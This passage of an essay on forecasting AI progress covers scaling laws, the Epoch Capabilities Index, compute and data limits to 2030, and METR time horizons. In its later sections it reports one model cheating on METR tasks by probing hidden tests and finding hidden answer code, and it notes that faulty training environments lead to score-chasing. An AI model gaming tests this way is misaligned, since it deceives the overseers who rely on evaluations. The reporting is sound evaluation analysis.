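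These are good results, but they extrapolate only a short distance. A factor of 6.7 is about 16 months of growth at the past decade's rate of fourfold a year. The curve fits also excluded runs that scored within 5 points of guessing, because such scores are too noisy. The method therefore works only once an ability has begun to show, and it would not have predicted the jumps that Wei and colleagues collected.

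Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) reach a much more pessimistic conclusion in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*. They re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study that had predicted scores from loss, and found smooth, predictable improvement on only 18 (39%). On the rest, scores fell as models improved, rose and then fell, jumped suddenly, or followed no clear trend.

They also found that small choices by the experimenter can change the result. Two research groups trained models on some of the same text and tested them on CommonsenseQA, a set of multiple-choice questions. One group's scores followed a clean trend, while the other's went up and down. The groups' experiments differed in details such as the number of answer choices. On another task, which of two bodies of training text looked better depended on whether researchers measured loss on web pages or on computer code. In at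 least one case, a task showed no trend in one group's results because the models' losses were too similar for a trend to be visible.

The two papers conflict less than they seem to. Krajewski and colleagues used popular benchmarks, trained their models with a consistent recipe and discarded scores near chance. Lourie and colleagues used a wider set of tasks from other people's experiments, and they concede that better techniques may eventually make such predictions routine. Techniques already show signs of improving. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) uses a neural network instead of a simple formula to extend the accuracy curves of published models. The network's average error on 66 tasks was 1.99%, compared with 3.56% for logistic curves.

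Loss tracks ability most closely when the training data stay the same. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) describes research that found that, with the data fixed, loss corresponds to ability even when a model's size, its architecture and the way it splits text into tokens change. More generally, though, *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) notes that models with nearly identical loss can differ substantially on tasks. AI companies change their training data from one generation to the next. They also train each model further after pre-training, and *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) points out that this can shift scores a great deal without any change in pre-training compute.

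A company that keeps its training recipe stable can predict its next model's scores fairly well on tests where its current models already do better than chance. Forecasts that cover all intellectual tasks several years ahead are much less reliable. Forecasters outside the companies mostly extrapolate the test scores directly rather than predicting them from loss.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

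Progress on a single benchmark is hard to extrapolate because models score near zero for years, then improve quickly until the benchmark saturates, meaning that scores are too close to the maximum to tell models apart. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) addresses this by putting many benchmarks on one scale. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, publishes a regularly updated version of this scale as the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI).

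The method gives each model m an ability C_m, and each benchmark b a difficulty D_b and a slope α_b. It then assumes that

score = σ(α_b(C_m − D_b)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)).

The function σ is the logistic curve, an S-shape running from 0 to 1. When a model's ability equals a benchmark's difficulty, the expected score is 50%. The slope depends on how much the questions vary in difficulty. If they are all about equally hard, the slope is steep and scores rise sharply once models reach that level.

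Ho and colleagues estimate GPT-4's ability at 1.60 and GPT-5's at 2.65. On a benchmark with difficulty 2 and slope 5, GPT-4 should score σ(−2), or 12%, and GPT-5 should score σ(3.25), or 96%. On WinoGrande, an easy test about what pronouns refer to, with difficulty 0 and slope 1, they should score 83% and 93%.

The researchers know only the scores and have to estimate the other numbers from them. They used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, dropped any model with three or fewer benchmark results, and had a computer search for the abilities, difficulties and slopes that best reproduce the scores. This method can compare GPT-2 and GPT-5 even if they were never tested on the same benchmark, as long as models in between share some benchmarks with each.

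The scale's zero point and unit are arbitrary, because adding 10 to every ability and difficulty would leave the predicted scores unchanged, and so would doubling them all and halving the slopes. Ho and colleagues set both by fixing WinoGrande's difficulty at 0 and its slope at 1. For the ECI, Epoch AI rescales the results so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet gets 130 and GPT-5 gets 150, so one unit in the paper equals roughly 24 ECI points.

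The best available models gained about 0.55 units a year (95% confidence interval 0.45 to 0.67), which is about the gap between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. On a benchmark with a slope of 1, a gain of that size multiplies the odds of a correct answer by about 1.7 each year. The scores rose nearly linearly over time, even though the method uses no information about release dates or compute.

Ability also rises roughly linearly with the logarithm of training compute. Within three families of Meta's Llama models, each trained with one recipe, ten times the compute added about 0.39 units on average. This average is uncertain, because the estimates for the three families range from 0.28 to 0.46. At that average rate, fourfold annual growth in compute would add about 0.23 units a year, and the rest of the trend has to come from better methods.

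This is a partial answer to the sceptics. Abilities, like loss, have followed a regular empirical trend, and the trend in abilities has lasted for several years. But it is a trend in an average over benchmarks. It helps little in predicting which new abilities will appear next, and no theory explains why it should stay linear.

The trend line has already bent upwards. When Ho and colleagues allowed for one change of slope, the best fit put it in April 2024, with growth of 0.35 units a year before and 0.69 after. That alone is weak evidence, because when they tested their method on simulated data with no acceleration, it detected one 38% of the time. Epoch AI later repeated the analysis on the ECI scale and found growth of about 8 points a year before April 2024 and 15 after. Its 90% interval for the speed-up was wide, from 1.3 to 3.1 times, and the change could have come at any point between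 March 2023 and August 2024.

The evidence became stronger when Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) compared several kinds of curve by how well each predicted later data that wasn't used to fit it. Progress had sped up on three of four measures: the ECI, the length of tasks that models can complete, and an index of maths benchmarks. The best fit was a pair of straight lines, one for ordinary models and a steeper one for reasoning models, which first appeared in September 2024. Curves that keep getting steeper did nearly as well on some measures, so the shape of the growth is still uncertain.

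The fourth measure, based on an unusual set of programming problems called WeirdML, showed no acceleration. Models get only five attempts and no outside tools, and AI companies have not focused their reinforcement learning on such problems. The data also covered only about a year before reasoning models, so a real change might have gone unnoticed. Still, the three measures that sped up rely heavily on maths and programming, where reinforcement learning is easiest because a computer can check answers automatically. Progress on work that is harder to check may not have sped up as much.

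Using data up to 1 September 2026, Epoch AI estimates that reasoning models improve by 14 points a year, compared with 6 for the earlier kind of model. The 24-point gain from GPT-4 to GPT-5 would take four years at the slower rate and about 20 months at the faster one. Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026, had the highest score in that data, at 162.5. No model released between then and mid-August beat it, but that period is too short to show a slowdown, and the data end before the release of GPT-6 Astra.

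All these rates depend on the choice of benchmarks. Ho and colleagues say theirs probably lean towards maths and reasoning and are far from covering all economically useful work. The weighting is also somewhat arbitrary, since splitting one benchmark into two similar halves would double its influence. The difficulty estimates for the newest and hardest benchmarks are especially uncertain, and probably too high, because few models have scored well on them.

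A single number also hides differences between models. Anthropic's Claude models do better than their index predicts on SWE-Bench Verified, a test of fixing real software, and worse on GeoBench, which tests whether a model can tell where a photograph was taken. In Epoch AI's data, Falcon-40B and Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B both have an index of about 104, but Falcon scores 25% on the maths test GSM8K and Qwen scores 66%. The Qwen model is a year and a half newer, and its developers presumably trained it on much more maths. The score can't show whether it is better at maths in general or only at questions like these.

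That problem gets worse if every company does the same thing. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, warn that benchmarks degrade quickly because test questions leak into training data and developers optimise for the tests, and that leading benchmarks often saturate within two years. If one company trains to a test, its model's unusually high score on that test will stand out. If all of them train to all the popular tests, every score rises together, and the index rises as if general ability had improved. The index does correlate well with the length of software tasks that models can complete (R² = 0.85), which suggests that it measures more than how well models have been trained to the tests, although those software tasks can also be marked by a computer.

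Finally, the ECI scale is anchored to two AI models, so it doesn't show how far models are from the best humans. Epoch AI makes the numbers easier to interpret by pairing them with test results. GPT-4, which scores about 126, solved 92% of the school problems in GSM8K and 1% of a mock version of AIME, a hard competition for secondary-school students. GPT-5, which scores 150, solved about 90% of the mock AIME and about a quarter of FrontierMath, a set of much harder problems.

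## How fast compute, data and algorithms are growing, and how long they can

A scaling law describes how models improve with more compute and data, but not how quickly compute and data will grow. If a lab's compute, data and methods all stay the same for a year, its next model will be no better than its last. Any forecast that models will improve steadily therefore depends partly on forecasts about chips, budgets and research.

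### Training compute

Epoch AI estimates that the training compute of frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, with a 90% confidence interval of four to six times. For AI models of many kinds, it finds growth of 4.4 times a year since 2010. The largest training run it knows of is xAI's Grok 4, which used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

The compute used in a training run is the number of chips times their speed times the length of the run. Adding chips has probably contributed most to the growth in compute since 2018, according to Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models*. Runs have also lengthened by a factor of about 1.4 each year, which accounts for about a third of the growth. Epoch AI expects runs to reach nine months around 2027 (90% interval 2025 to 2029) and argues that longer runs make little economic sense.

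A simple model shows why there is a limit to how long a training run should last. Suppose a developer wants the best possible model by a fixed date and can't change its chips or methods during the run. If the tools available at the start improve at a continuous rate g per year, the output of a run lasting L years is proportional to L·e^(−gL), which is largest when L = 1/g. If tools become four times as productive every year, then g = ln 4 ≈ 1.39, and the best length is a little under nine months. A developer planning a longer run would do better to wait and start with better tools. Without longer runs, fivefold growth in training compute would drop to about 3.6-fold, unless developers added chips faster.

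Chip supply is growing more slowly than the compute used in training runs. The computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from about sixfold in 2023. Epoch AI sees some signs of a further slowdown, but they aren't statistically significant and may reflect a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips.

The leading labs' computing power has grown faster than this supply because they have taken a larger share of it. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's computing power grew about fourfold a year in 2024 and 2025, while the world's stock of AI compute tripled in 2025. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together still used only 20 to 30% of the world's AI compute in 2025, according to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*. If their combined use grows fourfold a year and the world total grows 2.5 to 3 times a year, their share will rise from a quarter to 100% in three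 to five years. Other companies need chips too, so the labs can't reach 100%, and this source of growth should run out by about 2030 at the latest.

Anthropic spent $433 million on compute and infrastructure in 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone. Epoch AI estimates that this spending has grown about fourfold a year, compared with threefold for OpenAI.

### Text, synthetic data and practice tasks

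A larger training run also needs more data. With Chinchilla's ratio of about 20 tokens per parameter, the formula C = 6ND becomes C = 0.3D², so the data needed grows with the square root of compute. A run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP, 10,000 times GPT-4's compute, would need about 800 trillion tokens.

In its 2024 analysis *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?*, Epoch AI estimated that the indexed web holds about 500 trillion words of unique text. It expected the web to grow by half by 2030, and thought that images, video and audio might triple the amount of usable data. After adjusting for poor quality and for training on the same text several times, it put the supply at the equivalent of 400 trillion to 20 quadrillion tokens. The 800 trillion tokens are near the bottom of that range, so data seemed unlikely to run out first.

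That calculation understates the data needed, because developers now use far more tokens per parameter than Chinchilla's ratio to get models that are cheaper to run. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) put the excess at up to 100 times. With 100 times as many tokens per parameter, the same compute would use ten times as many tokens, or about 8 quadrillion. That is still within the range, but reaching it would require the more optimistic assumptions about video and repeated text to hold.

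Labs also train on synthetic data, which is text written by AI models. Patel and Han didn't test how far synthetic data can extend a body of text without harming the model. They see no particular reason to expect this approach to fail, but say that if it does, the main source of progress in pre-training will stall, because labs can't keep improving a fixed collection of text forever.

Reinforcement learning requires environments, which are practice tasks with a reliable way to mark the results. Anthropic runs thousands of them, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese report on an essay by Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer. People can always make more tasks, whereas the stock of human writing grows slowly. But every task needs sound marking, and Kaplan warns that intensive training can magnify a single flaw into a habit of chasing the score. He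 links some of Anthropic's recent alignment incidents to faulty environments. The limit may therefore be how fast a lab can check tasks, which is harder to forecast than the size of the web.

### Algorithmic progress and effective compute

Better methods let a developer reach the same performance with less compute. Effective compute is physical compute multiplied by this gain in efficiency. Suppose a lab trains a model with 10²⁵ FLOP. A year later, it has four times the compute, and its methods need only a sixth as much compute to reach a given result. Its new run of 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP is as good as a run of 2.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP with the old methods, which is 24 times the original compute. After three years at these rates, physical compute has grown 64-fold and effective compute almost 14,000-fold.

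The difference is large even with a scaling law's diminishing returns. With the exponent of 0.178 for loss above the floor, fourfold annual growth removes about 22% of that excess loss each year, and 24-fold growth removes about 43%.

The sixfold figure comes from Ho and colleagues, whose ability scores underlie the Epoch Capabilities Index. They assume that a model's ability is

C = k·ln F + b,

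where F is training compute, k measures how much extra compute helps, and b measures the quality of the methods. They estimated k within the three Llama families, where the recipe stays the same, and got an average of 0.168. They then calculated b for models at the frontier and found that it rose by 0.297 a year. To keep ability constant while b rises by that much, ln F has to fall by 0.297/0.168, so the compute required falls by a factor of e^1.77, or about 6, each year.

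This estimate is very uncertain because k is in the denominator of an exponent. The first Llama family gives a k of 0.18 and a yearly gain of 5 times, and Llama 2 gives 0.20 and 4 times. Llama 3.1 gives only 0.12, which implies a gain of 20 times, because if compute helps less, more of the progress must have come from better methods. Ho and colleagues are suspicious of the Llama 3.1 result but found no strong reason to throw it out. Their full range is 1 to 50 times a year, so with physical compute growing 4 times a year, effective compute could be growing 4 to 200 times a year.

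The estimate also depends on which models researchers track. Ho and colleagues found a rate of about 9 times a year, with a range of 3 to 40, when they tracked the models with the best methods for their compute instead of the most capable models.

Patel and Han measured progress directly and got a much lower number. They took publicly available training recipes and datasets from each year between 2019 and 2025, used combinations of them to train small models with up to 10¹⁹ FLOP, and scored the models on ten fairly easy benchmarks. Better data cut the compute needed by a factor of 12, and better models cut it by a factor of 3.7. The two gains were mostly independent, so together they reduced the compute needed about 44-fold in six years, or 1.9-fold a year.

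The experiment left out reinforcement learning and anything the companies keep secret, both of which could add a lot. It also used very small models. Patel and Han think careful data selection may matter less for big models, which have room to learn from mediocre text as well. Improvements to the models themselves may matter more at large scale, since many were designed to keep big training runs stable and within memory. A test at 10¹⁹ FLOP can measure almost none of the benefit of solving a problem that first appears at 10²⁵ FLOP.

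*Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) illustrates this with invented numbers. A mixture-of-experts design, which uses only part of the model for each token, might save 10% at 10²⁰ FLOP but make training four times as efficient at 10²⁵. A lab that adopted it while scaling up would record a large algorithmic gain, but a lab stuck at 10²⁰ would gain almost nothing. In that case the 4 and the 6 in the example above are not independent, and slower growth in compute would also slow measured progress in algorithms.

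How much this matters depends on how people measure progress. Davidson guesses that AI companies compare methods every few months, and over such a short period their scale changes too little to inflate their estimates of progress much. That seems reasonable for the companies' internal figures, but the problem is bigger for outsiders who compare models several years apart. Ho and colleagues didn't have enough data to check whether efficiency gains are the same at every scale, so they assumed that they are.

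Algorithmic progress also needs compute in a more direct way, because researchers have to run experiments. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a model in which the pace of progress is proportional to

(labour)^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45.

Doubling research compute with the same amount of labour would then speed up progress by 37%. Labour here includes work done by AI, which may be speeding up the search for better methods. A shortage of chips would limit training runs and also slow algorithmic progress, though the latter less than proportionally.

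### What Anthropic disclosed in December 2026

Kaplan, lead author of the 2020 scaling-law paper, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that algorithmic progress has dominated the growth in model capabilities over the past few years, 机器之心 reports. Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, with less than 10²⁶ FLOP, and often much less. That is under a fifth of the estimated training compute for Grok 4, released in 2025. Kaplan thinks a developer might be able to stay at the frontier without any single training run exceeding 10²⁶ FLOP.

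backslashN (2026) says in *backslashN's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, that the figure includes reinforcement learning. In a reply, Vladimir Nesov points out that "most" leaves room for Anthropic's largest models, such as Fable, to have used more. Compute can also go uncounted when a small model learns from a larger model's output. The small model needs little compute partly because the larger one has already been trained, and Ho and colleagues left such models out of their analysis for this reason.

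Even with those qualifications, 10²⁶ FLOP is surprisingly little for a company of Anthropic's size. A training run that size costs about $170 million on H100s, Nvidia's standard AI chip of a few years ago, if each chip runs at 40% of its peak speed and costs $2.50 an hour. Anthropic now spends that much on compute and infrastructure in less than two days. Most of its compute must go to serving customers, trying out ideas and generating data. Kaplan still calls compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research.

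Someone forecasting from compute alone, who expected a certain level of ability only when training runs reached 10²⁷ FLOP, would have predicted it too late. A trend line fitted to outside estimates of training compute may also be too steep, since Anthropic says people usually overestimate the compute its models need.

The loss figures that OpenAI and Anthropic have released also suggest that pre-training loss alone is a poor guide to a model's capability. GPT-4o and the reasoning model o1 had nearly the same pre-training loss, about 0.904 on OpenAI's test data, and o3's was barely lower at 0.902. But on Anthropic's internal version of the ECI, GPT-4o scored 127, o1 scored 142.5 and o3 scored 149. GPT-4.5 had a clearly lower loss than all three, 0.876, but scored only 137, below both o1 and o3.

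Progress in pre-training has sped up too. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) fitted two straight lines to OpenAI's figures. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after that. Steady growth in compute can't explain this sevenfold speedup. Better methods could, but so could a sudden jump in compute, or the use of training data that more closely resembles the test, which consists of OpenAI's own code. The ECI has not accelerated by nearly as much.

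If algorithms are the main driver of progress, a shortage of chips or electricity would slow it less than compute-based forecasts imply. But the forecast would also be harder to check. Outsiders can count data centres and read power companies' plans, but they have no similar way to tell when new algorithms will arrive.

### The limits to 2030

In 2024 Epoch AI estimated how large a training run could be by 2030 if developers were willing to pay for it.

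| Constraint | Likely supply by 2030 | Largest run it allows (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| Power at one site | 1 to 5 GW | 10²⁸ to 3 × 10²⁹ |
| Power across several US sites | 2 to 45 GW | 2 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³⁰ |
| Chips | 20 to 400 million H100 equivalents | 10²⁹ to 5 × 10³⁰ |
| Data | 400 trillion to 20 quadrillion tokens | 6 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³² |
| Latency | | 3 × 10³⁰ to 10³² |

Latency is the delay while signals pass through the model and between chips. Each training step has to finish before the next begins. Adding chips lets each step process more text, but beyond a certain point the model learns little from the extra text. This limit is far enough away to ignore for now. The analysis concluded that 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP was probably feasible by 2030, as large a jump from GPT-4 as GPT-4 was from GPT-2, and that power would run short first, followed by chips.

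Epoch AI based its power estimate on Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which was trained with 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP on 16,000 H100s. At 1,700 watts per chip, including cooling and other equipment, that run needed 27 MW. A run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP is 5,000 times larger. But Epoch AI expected chips to become four times as efficient by 2030, lower-precision arithmetic to double efficiency again, and runs to last three times as long. The larger run would therefore need only about 200 times as much power, or about 6 GW. All US data centres together used about 20 GW on average in 2024.

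Growth since then has kept the target within reach. Grok 4 used 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP in July 2025, so training runs would need to grow only threefold a year to reach 2 × 10²⁹ by the end of 2030. If they grew 2.5 times a year, as chip sales have lately, they would reach about 8 × 10²⁸. If they kept growing fivefold a year, they would reach about 3 × 10³⁰, which is more than even the most optimistic power estimate in the table allows. Growth can therefore continue until 2030, but probably at less than fivefold a year.

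Power looks a little less restrictive than it did in 2024. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports that the record power capacity of a single site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024. One of the recent record holders, built by Amazon for Anthropic at New Carlisle, has about 1.1 GW. If the record kept growing at the same pace, it would go from 1.1 GW to 5 GW, the top of the 2024 range, in under two years. Record computing capacity at a single site has doubled faster, every seven months according to Epoch AI, because newer chips do more computation per watt.

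Chip makers are also expanding quickly. The total computing power of the TPUs Broadcom shipped, the AI chips it makes with Google, doubled between the second and third quarters of 2026. But training competes for chips with a growing number of users. In May 2026 Epoch AI found that demand for AI output seemed to be growing much faster than the capacity to produce it. A lab that can sell all its chip time has to give up revenue to train a bigger model.

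Money may turn out to be the tightest limit. In April 2025 Epoch AI projected that the leading AI supercomputer of June 2030 would need 2 million chips, 9 GW and $200 billion, as PYMNTS's *AI Supercomputers May Run Into Power Constraints by 2030* reported. New Carlisle cost about $35 billion, and at the same price per gigawatt, 9 GW would cost nearly $290 billion. Annual spending is a bigger problem. If Anthropic's spending on compute kept growing fourfold a year, it would go from about $40 billion a year now to about $2.6 trillion in late 2029, or roughly 8% of the US economy. No company has ever had close to enough revenue to support that, so spending growth will have to slow unless AI has transformed the economy by then.

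Once spending and power stop growing, physical compute can grow only as fast as chips improve, which is about 1.4-fold a year, judging by the doubling times for power and computing capacity. Sohl-Dickstein's range of two to five years ends in August 2030, so most of it falls before these limits would slow growth much. A forecaster who thinks AI will take ten more years to outperform the best humans at all intellectual tasks can't assume that inputs will keep growing at today's rates.

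Companies could also choose to slow down sooner. 机器之心 reports that in November 2026 Dario Amodei announced Anthropic would delay pre-training its next frontier model by at least six weeks to work on security and alignment. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed common limits on pre-training loss, which labs would go beyond only once they could better understand and monitor their models. Binding limits of this kind would affect a forecast for 2030, which a six-week delay hardly changes.

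### The comparison with the brain

Growth rates alone don't show how much compute is enough. Sohl-Dickstein's reference point, about 10²⁷ operations in a human lifetime, assumes one operation per millisecond at every synapse, or connection between neurons. Eighty years is about 2.5 × 10⁹ seconds, so the figure implies about 4 × 10¹⁴ synapses:

4 × 10¹⁴ synapses × 10³ operations per second × 2.5 × 10⁹ seconds = 10²⁷ operations.

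The assumed number of synapses is reasonable, since common estimates run from 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵. The assumption of one operation per millisecond is much less certain. Neurons in the cortex fire only about once a second on average, and counting one operation per signal would lower the total to about 10²⁴, a twentieth of GPT-4's training run. If the detailed chemistry of each synapse matters, a computer might need a hundred operations per synapse per millisecond, which would raise the total to 10²⁹. Fivefold annual growth takes about seven years to cross that range, so nobody can use the comparison to tell whether human-level AI is due in two years or in nine.

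This is one good reason to call the figure only "suggestive", as he does. He is right that this much compute is not sufficient, because a developer could waste 10²⁷ operations on a bad design. Anthropic's disclosure also supports his guess that it is not necessary, since some of the best models of 2026 used less than a tenth of it. Brains and models also learn from very different material. A person who hears 20,000 words a day for 80 years hears about 600 million, while Chinchilla was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens.

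A listener at MIT objected that a fair count should include evolution and the billions of other people whose knowledge each person inherits. Sohl-Dickstein replied that a model benefits from other people's knowledge at least as much as a person does. The human genome compresses to about 700 megabytes, of which at most a few hundred concern brain development. He compares this information, inherited through evolution, to hyperparameters, the settings a developer chooses before training begins, since each brain still has to learn its own connections.

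The reply shows that evolution passes down little information, but even a small amount of information can be hard to find. No computer on Earth could find a 32-byte encryption key by trial and error, for example. Evolution may have needed a vast amount of trial and error to find a few hundred megabytes of useful information. AI developers also have to search for good settings, and the compute total for the final training run leaves out their failed experiments.

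## The length of tasks that AI can complete

METR, a research non-profit in Berkeley, measures AI models in hours of human work, because a compute total or a score on the ECI doesn't show how much of that work a model could take over. It defines a model's 50% time horizon as the time skilled people need for tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, credit METR's graph of these horizons with convincing many people that AI is advancing exponentially.

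### How METR measures a time horizon

In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) began with 170 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. One of the shortest, picking out which of four files is a shell script, takes a person about three seconds. Finding and fixing a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation takes nine minutes, and getting a 30-fold speedup from a program that tests trading strategies takes eight hours.

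The researchers hired professionals, with about five years' experience on average, and timed them doing the tasks. The study used more than 800 attempts, totalling 2,529 hours. A task's length is the geometric mean of the times of the successful attempts, so if one person needs two hours and another eight, the length is four hours. When nobody produced a usable time, a researcher estimated one.

Next, each model tries each task about eight times. It gets the same instructions as the people did, along with software that lets it run commands and use tools. A program marks every attempt as a pass or a fail. Kwa and colleagues then fit a curve for each model:

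p = σ(β(log h − log t)).

Here p is the chance of success, t is the task's length, and σ is the same S-shaped function that the ECI uses. The parameters h and β are fitted to the data. When t = h, the chance of success is 50%, so h is the 50% time horizon. β controls how quickly that chance falls as tasks get longer. Under this formula, the odds of success are (h/t)^β. An 80% chance of success means odds of four to one, so the 80% horizon is h·(1/4)^(1/β).

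Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, has a 50% horizon of about 12 hours and an 80% horizon of about 70 minutes, which makes β about 0.595. Its curve implies a 98% chance of completing a one-minute task, 81% for a one-hour task and 33% for a 40-hour task.

A 12-hour horizon refers to tasks that take people 12 hours, though it is often mistaken for how long the model can work alone. Models usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a web page where it posts new measurements, also explains that a thousand one-hour maths problems don't make a thousand-hour task, because a thousand people could share them out. A model's chance of success varies between tasks near its horizon, rather than being even on each one. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed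 on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

### How fast the horizon has grown

The last step is to plot each leading model's horizon, on a logarithmic scale, against its release date and fit a straight line. GPT-2 had a horizon of two seconds in 2019, and o3 had one of 110 minutes in April 2025. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* reported in March 2025 that the horizon was doubling about every seven months. A later revision, which added o3, puts the doubling time at 207 days, with a 95% interval of 166 to 240. The 80% horizons were four to six times shorter but doubled at nearly the same rate, every 204 days.

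In January 2026, METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* raised the number of tasks to 228 and the number that take eight hours or more from 14 to 31. The doubling time since 2019 stayed at about 196 days, but among models released since 2023 it was 131 days, with an interval of 107 to 161. The old set of tasks gave 165 days for the same period, so the measured speed depends substantially on the choice of tasks. The new set also changed the estimates for the same models, raising GPT-5's horizon by 55% and lowering those of two GPT-4 versions by 35% and 57%.

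Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* lists the most recent measurements, taken from METR's data file in October 2026.

| Model | 50% horizon (95% interval) | 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | 4.9 hours (2.7 to 10.4) | 49 minutes |
| GPT-5.2, December 2025 | 5.9 hours (3.3 to 13.6) | 66 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | 12.0 hours (5.3 to 60.6) | 70 minutes |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, February 2026 | 6.4 hours (3.9 to 11.6) | 90 minutes |
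| GPT-5.4, March 2026 | 5.7 hours (3.1 to 12.8) | 54 minutes |
| Claude Mythos Preview (early version), April 2026 | 17.4 hours (8.5 to 55.1) | 3.1 hours |

The confidence intervals are so wide that the order of these models is weak evidence of which can complete longer tasks. METR is more confident in the slope of the trend line than in the estimate for any one model, because an unusually easy or hard set of tasks shifts all the estimates in the same direction.

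Opus 4.6's figure of 12 hours is especially fragile. In a note on modelling choices, METR (2026) tried several reasonable alternatives, and most of them lowered it. Dropping the publicly available tasks cut it to 7 hours 11 minutes, mainly because Opus 4.6 did very well on a handful of public machine-learning problems. (Anthropic said it had not trained on them.) Counting every task shorter than 15 minutes as a pass cut the figure to 9 hours, even though this raised the model's score. Failing a few very easy tasks can lengthen a model's 50% horizon, because the failures flatten the fitted curve, which then crosses the 50% line at a longer task length.

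### Why the newest models have no reliable figure

METR warns that it can't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours with its present tasks. According to Metavert, only 5 of the 228 tasks take a person that long, and none takes more than 30 hours. When a model passes almost every task, it fails too few to show where its success rate drops to 50%. METR's page has no figures for Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 or any newer model, and its last logged update was in May 2026.

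OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol caused a further problem by cheating. That June, METR (2026) found more cheating by Sol than by any other public model it had tested with its standard set-up. On one task, Sol used its intermediate submissions to extract information about the hidden tests. On another, it found hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR normally counts such attempts as failures, which gives a horizon of 11.3 hours (5 to 40). Leaving them out gives 71 hours (13 to 11,400), and counting them as successes gives more than 270 hours. METR doesn't regard any of these numbers as a sound measurement. It judged from other benchmarks and the long-term trend that Sol was not far beyond the best existing models.

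A longer test would help, but someone has to write each task, check its scoring and pay people to attempt it. One attempt by a professional at a task that takes a month of work costs a month's wages. By December 2026, METR had published a report in whose title it described the abilities relevant to AI research as "getting harder to measure".

### Extending the line to a month and a year

A work month is about 167 hours and a work year about 2,000. To get from 12 hours to 167, the horizon has to double log₂(167/12) ≈ 3.8 times. Getting to 2,000 takes 7.4 doublings. The 80% horizon starts at 70 minutes, so it needs 7.2 and 10.7 doublings. Counting from Opus 4.6's release in early February 2026 gives these dates:

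| Horizon | Doubling every 131 days | Doubling every 207 days |
|---|---|---|
| Work month, 50% success | June 2027 | April 2028 |
| Work year, 50% success | September 2028 | April 2030 |
| Work month, 80% success | August 2028 | February 2030 |
| Work year, 80% success | December 2029 | March 2032 |

Kwa and colleagues expected AI to reach a 50% time horizon of one work month between mid-2028 and mid-2031. Even the slower rate now gives an earlier date because of progress since then. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a horizon of about an hour in February 2025. Doubling every 207 days would have taken the record to about 3.2 hours by the time Opus 4.6 came out, and doubling every 131 days would have taken it to 6.2 hours.

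The choice of rate moves the work-year date by about a year and a half, and the uncertainty in Opus 4.6's horizon adds more. A forecast that starts from the top of its interval and uses the faster rate has the 50% horizon reaching a work year in November 2027. Starting from the bottom and using the slower rate moves that date to December 2030. Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 had 50% horizons of about six hours, compared with 12 for Opus 4.6. Starting from six hours delays the 50% dates in the table by one doubling, which is four to seven months.

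*METR Time Horizons*, a forum post written soon after version 1.1, calculates that the horizon has grown about tenfold a year since 2024, up from threefold before. It predicts a return to the slower pace in 2026 or 2027, for much the same reasons as Ord, who argues that reinforcement learning can't keep growing so cheaply. Commenters noticed that the 80% horizon already seemed to be lagging, since it had barely moved between GPT-5.2 and Opus 4.6 while the 50% horizon doubled. Two months later Mythos Preview reached 3.1 hours at 80%, more than twice Opus 4.6's figure, so this sign of a slowdown didn't last.

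AI may already be close to completing month-long tasks in some kinds of work. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) describes MirrorCode, a benchmark on which models have to recreate a complex program in another language without seeing its source code. Current models can complete some of these tasks that would take people weeks. But a model that rebuilds a program can keep comparing its version with the original, and few month-long jobs can be checked so easily.

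### How long the long tasks really take

METR has measured human times for only 5 of the 31 tasks in version 1.1 that take eight hours or more. The other 26 lengths are estimates, and according to METR's modelling note, about 80% of its estimates fall within a factor of four of the true length. With errors this large, some tasks are at the top of the range only because someone overestimated their length, so the highest horizons are probably too high. A rough correction in the note lowers Opus 4.6's horizon by 25 to 40%, but the size of the correction is very uncertain.

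A small number of tasks can also distort an individual result. *How to game the METR plot* gives the example of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which passed almost 60% of tasks lasting one to two hours but got a horizon of only 59 minutes. Its failure on every task between two and four hours lowered the whole curve.

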